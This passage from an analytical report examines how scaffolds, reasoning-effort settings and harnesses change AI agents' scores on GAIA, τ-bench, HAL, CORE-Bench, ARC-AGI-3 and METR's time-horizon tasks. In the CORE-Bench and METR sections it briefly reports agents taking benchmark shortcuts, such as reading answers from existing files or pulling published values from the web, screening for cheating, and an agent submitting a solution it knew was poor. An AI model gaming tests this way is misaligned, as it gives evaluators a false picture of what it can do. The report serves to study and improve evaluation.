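A best-minus-worst gap also doesn't distinguish a scaffold that helps from one that hurts. Haiku's gap is large mostly because planner-then-executor did so badly, whereas Opus's Level 2 gap is large because ReAct did badly. Someone who has only a ReAct score needs to know how far the best scaffold exceeds ReAct. With all runs included, that margin at Level 2 was roughly flat across tiers, at 11 points for Haiku, 10 for Sonnet and 14 for Opus. With the faulty runs removed, it rose across tiers, from 19 points for Haiku to 22 for Sonnet and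 28 for Opus.

### Different tools and no reasoning

The ReAct agent used a web browser, while the two structured scaffolds had a text editor and a search tool, which used the model provider's own search where available. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools and lists the difference as a limitation. Opus's advantage over its ReAct score may therefore come from better search rather than from planning or rating. That advantage is still an elicitation gap, since the scaffold supplies the tools, but it can't be credited to the structure of the loop.

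Only the two structured scaffolds have equal tools. With the faulty runs removed, Haiku's scores in these two scaffolds differ by 25 points at Level 1 and 26 at Level 2. Sonnet's and Opus's differ by less than 4 points at either level, and none of those differences is distinguishable from zero. Haiku, the weakest of the Claude models, was therefore by far the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, much as Starace had predicted. But the choice also mattered for at least one strong model, Gemini, which scored 11 points higher in planner-then-executor at Level 2.

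With the faulty runs removed, planner-actor-rater beat ReAct on Level 2 by 19 to 28 points for the three Claude models, but by only 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, and these two smaller gaps could be noise. Starace concludes that the model's family matters more than its tier. However, each company's search tool is different, so the change from browser to search may have helped the Claude models more than the others.

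The rater's contribution is also uncertain. Starace reports that under planner-actor-rater, 57% of Level 2 runs with a failed tool call still ended in a correct answer, compared with 38% under ReAct. These figures average over models, and the 57% includes only one Haiku run, which succeeded. GPT-5.5, which supplied most of the planner-actor-rater cases, recovered 66% of the time with planner-actor-rater and 65% with ReAct.

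Reasoning mode was off throughout. The registered plan was to turn it on, but pilot runs showed that its cost varied unpredictably between providers. A chain of thought serves some of the same purpose as a written plan, so a planning scaffold may add less when the model reasons before it acts. The gaps were therefore measured without reasoning and could be quite different with it. Starace also sent no reasoning setting to any provider, so if one company's default includes some reasoning, its model had an advantage over the Claude models.

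The GAIA answers used here are public, so models may have memorised some of them. A memorised answer would probably be correct in any scaffold, which would make the gaps smaller. Starace planned to check the results on GAIA's private test questions but did not. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its size and registered hypotheses make it more informative than most scaffold comparisons, but confirming the exact gaps would take a replication that gives every scaffold the same tools.

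### The gap that chance alone produces

A best-minus-worst gap can never be negative, so random noise makes it positive even when all the scaffolds are equally good. Suppose three scaffolds each have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tests each on 86 independent tasks. The standard deviation of each measured score is

σ = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 86) ≈ 5.4 points.

For any three scores, the gap between the highest and lowest is half the sum of the three pairwise differences, ignoring their signs. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, each such difference averages 2σ/√π. The expected gap is therefore

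½ × 3 × 2σ/√π = 3σ/√π ≈ 1.69σ,

or about 9 points. By symmetry, the best of the three scores is on average about 4.6 points above the true rate, so an evaluator who reports only the best scaffold would overstate the model's success rate by that much.

Starace's experiment is less noisy than this example because it gives each question three attempts and tests every scaffold on the same questions. The same reasoning, applied to the confidence intervals for the pairwise differences, suggests that equally good scaffolds would differ by about 4 to 6 points by chance. The Level 1 gaps for Gemini (5.7) and GPT-5.5 (3.8) are about that size. Haiku's gaps of 20 points or more, Gemini's 17 at Level 2 and either of Opus's Level 2 figures are much larger than chance would give.

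GPT-5.5's Level 2 gap of 5.8 points between its best and worst scaffolds is probably mostly noise. Pairwise comparisons are the better test of whether scaffolds differ, and none of GPT-5.5's three pairwise differences is distinguishable from zero. Starace calls the gap a borderline case because its 95% interval, 1.9 to 13.2, excludes zero, but an interval for a maximum minus a minimum will almost always exclude zero, whatever the true difference.

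### What the cheap setup saved

Using a small model saved little money in this experiment, though evaluators often choose small models for that reason. At Level 2, a Haiku run in ReAct cost about $0.26 and an Opus run about $0.32, based on published token prices. Haiku is much cheaper per token, but it made 30 tool calls per run, compared with 13 for Opus, and processed about four times as many tokens. Haiku cost more per correct answer, at $0.83 compared with $0.57 for Opus.

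The plain ReAct loop wasn't the cheapest scaffold for the other companies' models either. On Level 2, planner-then-executor was both the cheapest and the most accurate scaffold for Gemini and GPT-5.5, and with Gemini it cost $0.23 per correct answer. ReAct's browser may explain part of the cost difference, because browsing can take several calls where a search takes one. The calculated costs also leave out some charges for the providers' search tools, which makes the structured scaffolds look somewhat cheaper than they were.

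### Four scaffolds on τ-bench

A much smaller experiment, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), also compared scaffolds across model tiers. It used τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer by calling tools. Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o each attempted the same 15 retail tasks once in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds: structured tool calling, a version with worked examples (few-shot), a loop of actions without written reasoning (act), and ReAct.

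| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

Each of the 15 tasks adds 0.067 to the score. Sonnet beat Haiku by one task in three of the scaffolds and by three tasks in the few-shot one. The scaffold made a bigger difference. GPT-4o solved four fewer tasks with ReAct than with tool calling, and the two Claude models each solved three fewer. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in the act scaffold and came last in ReAct.

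These differences are too small to establish much. When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet with tool calling under the same configuration, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks that had failed passed on the rerun. If two flips in 15 are typical, the gap between the best and worst of four equally good scaffolds would be about 0.14 by chance. The observed gaps were 0.20 to 0.27. None of their tests comparing a model's best and worst scaffolds found a significant difference, and they present the results only as estimates.

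ReAct came last for all three models. If the four scaffolds were equally good and the models' results were independent, the same scaffold would finish last for all three about one time in 16. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that ReAct understated what these models could do on τ-bench, even compared with structured tool calling, which is just as simple.

### Model and scaffold as shares of variance

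In Zhang and colleagues' data, the scaffold explains 2.9% of the variance in results and the model explains 0.8%. Differences between tasks explain most of the rest. In their study of scientific agents, Ríos-García and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the scaffold, which accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variance.

To get this figure, they first gave the three models exam questions in each scientific domain and used item response theory, the approach behind the ECI, to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in that domain. They then fitted a regression that predicts success from these abilities, the domain and scope of the task, the scaffold, and how detailed the tool descriptions were. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, domain and scope for 30.1%, and the detail of the tool descriptions for 0.1%. Because they estimated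 reasoning ability separately for each domain and let its effect vary with the task, the 41.4% does not purely reflect differences between models, though their abstract attributes it to the base model.

The regression gives each scaffold one effect that applies to every model. If a scaffold helps one model and hurts another, the two effects partly cancel and the scaffold's share looks small. On Level 2 of GAIA, for example, Opus scored higher with planner-then-executor than with ReAct, while Haiku scored lower.

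The choice of models matters even more. A simple variance split of Starace's 15 Level 2 scores, with the faulty runs removed, attributes 75% of the variation to the model, 13% to the scaffold and the rest to particular combinations of the two. Without Haiku, the model's share drops to 24% and the scaffold's rises to 54%, although the remaining scores are unchanged. With all runs counted, the scaffold's share still rises when Haiku is left out, from 4% to 17%. Including a very weak model widens the spread of scores, which makes other factors look less important.

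The same applies to Ríos-García and colleagues, who compared two similar scaffolds and three very different models. In inorganic analysis, for example, the strongest and weakest models differed in reasoning ability by more than five standard units. The small share they attribute to the scaffold is therefore compatible with a gap of 14 or 28 points when a single model gets a different loop and tools.

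Stronger evidence for their view that better scaffolds can't make up for a weak model comes from a separate experiment. They replayed part of an earlier successful run, including its reasoning and tool results, before letting the agent continue. Agents building a machine-learning pipeline beat the baseline after one or two replayed steps. Agents identifying unknown ions or working out a molecule's structure improved only after receiving nearly the whole solution. On those last two tasks, the model seems to be the main limit, although replaying early steps is different from giving an agent a better search tool or a larger budget.

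## More reasoning effort on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Starace ran every model on GAIA with reasoning switched off, so those scores may understate the models for a reason unrelated to the scaffold. How much they understate them depends on how much agents gain from reasoning longer. A large 2025 comparison of effort settings found no consistent gain, but tests of newer models mostly find one.

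### What an effort setting changes

Developers usually make a reasoning model by training a language model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes a long chain of thought about a maths or coding problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes chains like those that led to correct answers more likely. In an agent, the model can write such a chain before every action. With more reasoning effort, the shop agent might work out before its first call that the order tool needs a customer number, or compare the delivery dates a second time before answering.

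The effort setting doesn't alter the model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) writes a model's ordinary output as

ŷ = I₀(f_θ, x),

where x is the input, f_θ is the model with its trained parameters θ, and I₀ is a procedure for running it on a fixed budget. Raising the effort gives that procedure a larger budget and keeps θ the same. Choosing a larger model replaces θ, and with it what the model knows. One can partly make up for the other, since the survey cites results in which smaller models with well-chosen budgets beat much larger ones. For capability as a maximum, effort is one more setting to vary.

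Companies also use the word "effort" for different things. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, the effort setting on Claude Opus 4.5 controls how many tokens the model spends on responses, tool calls and reasoning together, while a separate extended-thinking option raises the budget for reasoning alone.

More thinking can make a run cheaper if it saves enough steps. Claude Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. At these prices, reading the roughly 417,000 tokens in the fifty-step run described earlier would cost $6.26. If 1,000 tokens of thinking before each action cut the run to 35 steps, reading would cost $3.20 and thinking $2.63, for a total of $5.83. If the thinking saved only ten steps, the run would cost more than before. These figures ignore discounts for cached text and assume that the scaffold drops old thoughts from the history.

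### Thirty-six comparisons

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 single-task runs, at a cost of about $40,000. Three of the benchmarks involve the web (GAIA, AssistantBench and Online Mind2Web), three involve scientific work (CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench and SciCode), and two involve programming (USACO's olympiad problems and a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified). The ninth is the airline part of τ-bench.

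Most of the scaffolds were built for one benchmark, but Kapoor and colleagues also wrote a generalist scaffold with the same tools for every benchmark. The specialised scaffold beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, and in 11 of 12 on the SWE-bench subset.

To study the effect of reasoning effort, "Holistic Agent Leaderboard" tested three Claude models with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini at its low and high settings. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 thinking tokens. OpenAI doesn't publish how many tokens its settings correspond to.

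The higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract overstates this by saying that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. In the detailed results, excluding a few pairs from incomplete sets of runs, accuracy fell in 17 comparisons, rose in 15 and stayed the same in 4, with an average gain of 0.4 points. The table shows some of the larger changes and one tie, with the cost of running the whole benchmark once.

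| Benchmark (tasks) | Model | Scaffold | Accuracy, lower to higher effort | Cost, lower to higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (307) | o4-mini | Specialised | 30.9% to 58.0% | $21 to $44 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (45) | o4-mini | Generalist | 15.6% to 35.6% | $23 to $45 |
| AssistantBench (33) | Claude Opus 4.1 | Specialised | 7.3% to 13.8% | $385 to $780 |
| SWE-bench subset (50) | Claude Opus 4.1 | Specialised | 54.0% to 54.0% | $1,790 to $1,600 |
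| CORE-Bench Hard (45) | Claude Opus 4.1 | Specialised | 51.1% to 42.2% | $412 to $510 |
| τ-bench Airline (50) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generalist | 56.0% to 44.0% | $42 to $35 |
| τ-bench Airline (50) | Claude Opus 4.1 | Generalist | 54.0% to 32.0% | $180 to $140 |

The higher setting was cheaper in 14 of the 36 comparisons, and 12 of those 14 were among the 24 Claude pairs. Agents that think may take fewer steps, as in the calculation above, or they may give up sooner. Either way, a 4,096-token budget often added little to the total computing an agent used, so the Claude comparisons test a fairly small increase in effort.

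### What one run per setting can show

Because of the cost, Kapoor and colleagues ran most configurations only once. If the two runs in a pair are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin on the difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ on n tasks is

1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n).

With 50 tasks and rates near 50%, the margin is about 20 points. Only three of the 36 differences exceed their margin: o4-mini's gain on USACO, its gain on CORE-Bench Hard with the generalist scaffold, and Opus 4.1's loss on τ-bench Airline. Chance alone would produce about two such differences in 36 comparisons. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the 27-point gain on USACO remains significant, at about seven standard errors from zero.

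HAL therefore gives good evidence that low effort badly understated o4-mini's ability at olympiad programming, but no firm evidence that high effort lowered any model's accuracy. The strongest sign of a real loss is on the airline tasks, where three of the four models tested at two effort levels did worse with more effort and the fourth, Claude Opus 4, scored the same. But across nine benchmarks, chance alone will usually make at least one look bad. A task-by-task comparison, which the published logs should allow, could detect smaller effects than these margins suggest.

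Other features of the experiment add noise. If a configuration ran more than once, the leaderboard reports its best run, which favours settings that got more attempts. In three of the benchmarks, roughly 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, and more reasoning may not help with those.

The largest score difference between effort levels in the detailed results is not among the 36 comparisons. Claude Opus 4 in the generalist scaffold scored 30.3% on GAIA without reasoning and 64.8% with it. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.4% without reasoning in the same scaffold, so a fault in the Opus run without reasoning could plausibly explain much of the difference.

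### How more thinking could hurt an agent

An agent may reason at length instead of acting. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this in about 4,000 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in *The Danger of Overthinking*. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning and failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. It took three forms: writing elaborate plans with little action, issuing several dependent actions at once without waiting for results, and ending a task based on a predicted outcome without checking it. A language model scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10, without being told whether the run had succeeded. Four experts scored 20 runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the language model's.

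Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer tasks. Among reasoning models, each extra point on the overthinking score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But this is a correlation across models, and weaker models may both overthink more and fail more. Cuadron and colleagues found that smaller versions of the same model had higher overthinking scores.

In their one direct test of effort, however, OpenAI's o1 did better with more of it, solving 29.1% of tasks at high effort and 21.0% at low effort, for $1,400 and $400. Its average overthinking score was also lower at high effort (2.43, compared with 2.77). Overthinking in this sense is therefore different from thinking for a long time, and allowing more reasoning may even reduce it. Changing the interface had a larger effect than raising effort. When they let o1 at high effort use structured tool calling,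 its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05.

They also found that running o1 three times at low effort and keeping the run with the lowest overthinking score cost less than one run at high effort and solved slightly more tasks (30.3%, for $1,200).

Long reasoning can also fill the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on company data workflows, all 65 runs that exhausted the context window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models. Higher effort filled it sooner. The model's score rose from 21.1 at low effort to 26.3 at medium, then fell to 24.4 at high.

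The extra text may do some harm even before it fills the window, since OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that a fuller context can slightly impair performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that an agent has to learn by playing, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned less per action and scored higher when OpenAI kept its earlier reasoning available and compressed the older history. What the scaffold keeps can therefore matter more than how much the model is allowed to write. HAL's agents may have performed worse because they called OpenAI's models through an older interface that does not carry reasoning over from one call to the next.

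Finally, a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to adopt a wrong assumption. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions where this happens. One type describes two items, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less. When predicting students' grades, models that reasoned longer relied less on sensible predictors and more on plausible but wrong ones. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

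In some of these experiments, Gema and colleagues requested different amounts of reasoning. In others, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as length increased under the second method, but it did not fall under the first. The second method doesn't show whether longer reasoning caused the errors, because a model may reason for longer after it has already made a mistake.

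These were single questions without tools, chosen to show the effect, and the same models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. Agents encounter a lot of irrelevant text in web pages and tool results, so a similar effect is plausible. But unlike a model answering a single question, an agent can test an assumption by acting on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes agents sticking with a wrong idea about a game, but it doesn't compare effort levels, so it can't show that more thinking makes this worse.

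### Effort levels on models from 2026

The newest models Kapoor and colleagues tested date from August 2025. *Argo-Bench* provides better evidence about current models, because it compares each one's scores at every effort level the model offers. For the GPT-6 and Claude models, every increase in effort raised the score, and the step from high to extra-high alone added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Kimi K3 gained 10.1 points from low to high and another 5.8 from high to its maximum.

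Four other models had a dip somewhere:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |

The dips are between 0.5 and 1.9 points, small enough that some may be noise. All four models still scored higher at their highest setting than at their lowest, so a comparison of only those two settings, like HAL's, would have shown a gain for each. Each model's averages cover only the tasks it completed at every level, so they could miss some harm if high effort made certain tasks impossible to finish.

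With more reasoning effort, an agent can solve more tasks overall but fail some that it solved with less. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that a model called Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, losing eight tasks and gaining five.

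Chance could explain much of this. A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts will fail it four times in a row about a quarter of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. The result is consistent with no change at the top of the range. Also, 76 of 89 tasks were already solved, which left little room for improvement.

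Easy tasks can completely hide the benefit of extra effort. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two software projects. The model got full marks at every level, so the comparison couldn't have shown any gain. On one project, an engine for business software, the cost rose from $1.00 at low effort to $4.37 at extra-high. An evaluator loses nothing by choosing low effort on such tasks, because more effort raises the cost without improving the score.

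The pattern in HAL therefore does not hold for the leading models of 2026 on *Argo-Bench*, where testing at low effort understates what nearly all of them can do. Newer models may have learned to use reasoning between tool calls, but the experiments also differ in tasks, scaffolds and how much they increased effort. Because the highest setting still isn't always the best, an evaluator who has the budget should test several levels and check the best one on new runs.

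### Effort or a newer model

A new model often arrives with new effort settings, and a headline comparison may change both at once. Holding one fixed at a time separates them:

p(new, high) − p(old, low) = [p(new, low) − p(old, low)] + [p(new, high) − p(new, low)].

The first bracket is the gain from the new generation at low effort, and the second is the gain from raising effort in the new model. The split depends on which change is counted first, as it did for model and scaffold on GAIA. It also assumes that "low" means the same thing in both generations, which is doubtful because companies redefine their settings. Matching the two models by cost per task avoids relying on the labels, but price changes then affect the comparison.

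Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* makes a similar comparison on AutomationBench, a set of business tasks. At the same cost per task, Opus 5 passed about 1.5 times as many tasks as the next-best model. Even at its lowest effort setting, it passed more than any other model. If these figures from the model's maker are right, no effort setting on the competing models that Anthropic tested would have made up for the difference between the models.

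The effects of reasoning effort and the harness are easy to confuse, as two ARC-AGI-3 results show. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 at the lower "high" setting in a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. Because the harness changed along with the effort setting, comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of effort.

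In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's score in the standard harness was 62 points higher, a much larger gain than any increase in reasoning effort produced in HAL or *Argo-Bench*. Most of that gain probably comes from the newer model, but measuring its share would require running both models at several effort levels in the same harness.

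## Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on CORE-Bench and on METR's tasks

Two teams compared Claude Opus 4.5 in a general-purpose scaffold with the same model in Claude Code. These comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the harness than GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores do. Claude Code nearly doubled the model's score on CORE-Bench but made almost no difference on the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons.

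### Two corrections to one CORE-Bench score

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks questions about the results. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and find the answers in the output. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested models in CORE-Agent, a scaffold its team wrote to make swapping models easy. Opus 4.5 solved 19 of the 45 tasks (42%) with this scaffold.

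The researcher Nicholas Carlini then sent the team a scaffold based on Claude Code. Opus 4.5 solved 35 tasks (78%) with this scaffold, the team reported in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. That run cost $87, according to HAL's leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, while two runs of Opus 4.5 that scored 42% cost $153 and $169. These prices don't account for discounts on cached text.

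Carlini also found errors in the grading. The team had solved each task by hand three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their own results. The usual formula for such an interval is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where x̄ is the average of the n manual results, s is their standard deviation and t is a factor that depends on n. With three results, the interval extends about five standard deviations either way. But some programs give exactly the same number every time. In those cases s was zero, the interval shrank to a single point, and the scorer rejected answers with a tiny rounding difference. Other questions allowed more than one valid reading, and the scorer accepted only one of them.

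These problems affected eight tasks. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and accepted all eight. They dropped a ninth task because the paper's dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95% with two failures left, which matches 42 correct answers out of 44. The regrading apparently added seven successes, compared with 16 from the new scaffold.

Only the 95% score includes the regrading, so the gap between 42% and 95% doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold alone. The scorer may also have wrongly rejected some of CORE-Agent's answers. CORE-Agent's score on the 44 remaining tasks would be 43% if the scorer made no such errors, and 61% if it made them on all eight faulty tasks. Claude Code's advantage on the corrected tasks was therefore between 34 and 52 points.

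The grading errors had mattered little when the benchmark was new and the best agent scored about 20%. Stronger agents got further and often solved tasks in valid ways the team had not expected. The scores were still lower bounds, but they became looser as agents improved.

### Four Claude models in two scaffolds

Carlini's scaffold also ran three older Claude models. The table gives the percentage of the 45 tasks each model solved, before any regrading. For CORE-Agent, it uses each model's best score.

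| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 46.7 | +13.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4 | 62.2 | +17.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 | −8.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 | +35.6 |

Each cell is one run of 45 tasks, so the 95% margin on each change is about 20 points, and only Opus 4.5's gain exceeds it. Opus 4.1 was the only model that did worse in Claude Code, but the loss was four tasks and appears only in comparison with the CORE-Agent run without reasoning, which scored 51%. The CORE-Agent run with reasoning scored 42%, the same as Claude Code.

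The HAL team said they were unsure but offered two hypotheses: Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped less capable models, may have hindered a more capable one. The table doesn't strongly support either hypothesis, since Sonnet 4.5 gained only two more tasks than Sonnet 4 did.

The result still undermined the leaderboard team's expectation that models and scaffolds would be loosely coupled, so that one scaffold could be used to compare all models. Opus 4.1 was the best of these four models in CORE-Agent but the worst in Claude Code.

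### The same scaffolds on repaired tasks

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on the two hypotheses in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20, where an agent could, for example, read the answer from an existing file. They repaired or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. They then ran three models in CORE-Agent, in the open-source harness OpenCode, and in the model developer's own harness (Claude Code for Opus and Codex for GPT-5.4).

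| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Maker's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 94.9 |

Claude Code's advantage over CORE-Agent with Opus 4.5 fell from 36 points to 8, which is within the margin of error of about 15 points for 39 tasks. Most of the change came from the model's score with CORE-Agent, which rose from 42% to 82%. Correcting the eight grading errors could have raised that score to 61% at most. The other repairs, the new tasks or changes to CORE-Agent may account for the rest of the increase. Regrading the original CORE-Agent run against all the corrected answers would help separate these causes.

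Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, so the scaffold's instructions do not hold back capable models in general. GPT-5.4 now has the large gap, scoring 44 points lower with CORE-Agent than with Codex at the same reasoning effort. OpenAI may have tuned it for Codex, but it also scored 85% with OpenCode, which OpenAI did not build, though it ran at high effort there and at medium with the other two. More likely, GPT-5.4 and CORE-Agent work badly together.

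On one task, for example, the links to the paper's data in CORE-Agent pointed to a folder from another run, so the input folder appeared empty. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a value from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6, in the same scaffold, replaced the links and solved the task. GPT-5.4 also solved it in Codex and OpenCode, where it found and fixed a different problem, a crash.

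The scaffold also affected how the models looked for answers. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 read a value off a picture of a figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex runs. Opus 4.5 did so in 62% of its CORE-Agent runs and 3% of its Claude Code runs. Reading a figure worked 93% of the time after the paper's code ran cleanly, but only 47% after the agent abandoned that code. Agents in CORE-Agent were also less likely to repair the original code, which usually succeeded, and more likely to rewrite it, which often failed.

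Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but on 12 of the 39 tasks it succeeded in only one of the two. It solved every task in at least one of the scaffolds tested. Some of these differences are probably due to luck, since each scaffold had one attempt per task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

To calculate METR's time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks that take between a second and 30 hours. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its results:

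p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is how long the task takes people who succeed at it, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

METR found that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. On that curve, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and about 36% of two-hour tasks. A rise from 42% to 78% on tasks of a single length, like the one on CORE-Bench, would mean a horizon about six times as long.

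### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own scaffolds

METR mostly uses two scaffolds, the plain ReAct loop and Triframe. Triframe makes several model calls before each action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

Codex is closer to ReAct than to Triframe, since it is a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search a codebase or plan the next steps. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has optimised its scaffold for its own models, while METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe for any particular company's.

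In February 2026, METR measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Preliminary data suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe. This means each commercial harness was compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for that model, and only the Opus comparison used a plain loop, ReAct. Codex might have looked better for GPT-5 if it had been compared with ReAct.

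METR found that the commercial harness Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. Codex, also a commercial harness, gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks and runs used. In Kwa and colleagues' version, a program draws families of related tasks at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, so a sample can repeat some tasks and omit others. The program then refits the horizons for each sample.

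The 50.7% figure means that a different draw of tasks and runs would have favoured Claude Code about as often as ReAct. Triframe beat Codex in 85.5% of samples, which is weak evidence that METR's scaffold performs better. In an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, one scaffold would have to win about 97.5% of samples. If the bootstrap differences are roughly normal, Codex is about one standard error behind Triframe.

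These percentages don't measure how large a difference the test could have missed. If the standard error on the ratio of two horizons were a factor of 1.5 and the split were near 50%, the 95% interval would run from less than half to more than double, so Claude Code could still have doubled the horizon. If the standard error were a factor of 1.1, the interval would exclude changes of more than about 20% either way. A sixfold gain, equivalent to the original CORE-Bench result, would be very unlikely in either case.

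### Tokens, rough edges and a missing user

METR checked for several ways its setup might have disadvantaged the commercial harnesses. It read transcripts from tasks where the harnesses did much worse than its own scaffolds, found that the scorer had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. It also screened all runs for cheating.

METR also considered whether the token budget was too small for Claude Code, which might use more tokens than ReAct for the same work. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task in both scaffolds, and GPT-5 had 16 million. METR plotted the score each agent would have had at smaller budgets, counting any run unfinished at that budget as a failure. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR reran that agent with 32 million tokens, and its preliminary time horizon barely changed.

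METR's tests have other limits. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might use Codex much better than GPT-5 does, though METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. METR also calls its adaptations of both harnesses rough, and expects that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could moderately improve performance.

Some failures came from using the harnesses without a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report that offered further help, such as committing its changes, although no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that did not print the results.

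### Whether METR's scaffolds are too weak

METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own simpler scaffolds. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown a major improvement either. METR ran the tests in response to a common criticism that its scaffolds probably understate what the models can do, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put much work into Claude Code and Codex and many programmers rely on them. METR adds that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes, while its tasks give the agent no human input.

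This is a good reply for autonomous work on METR's tasks. It doesn't contradict the experience of programmers who find the products much better, because those programmers work under different conditions. It also covers only a few models, though METR thinks the difference is probably small for other recent models too.

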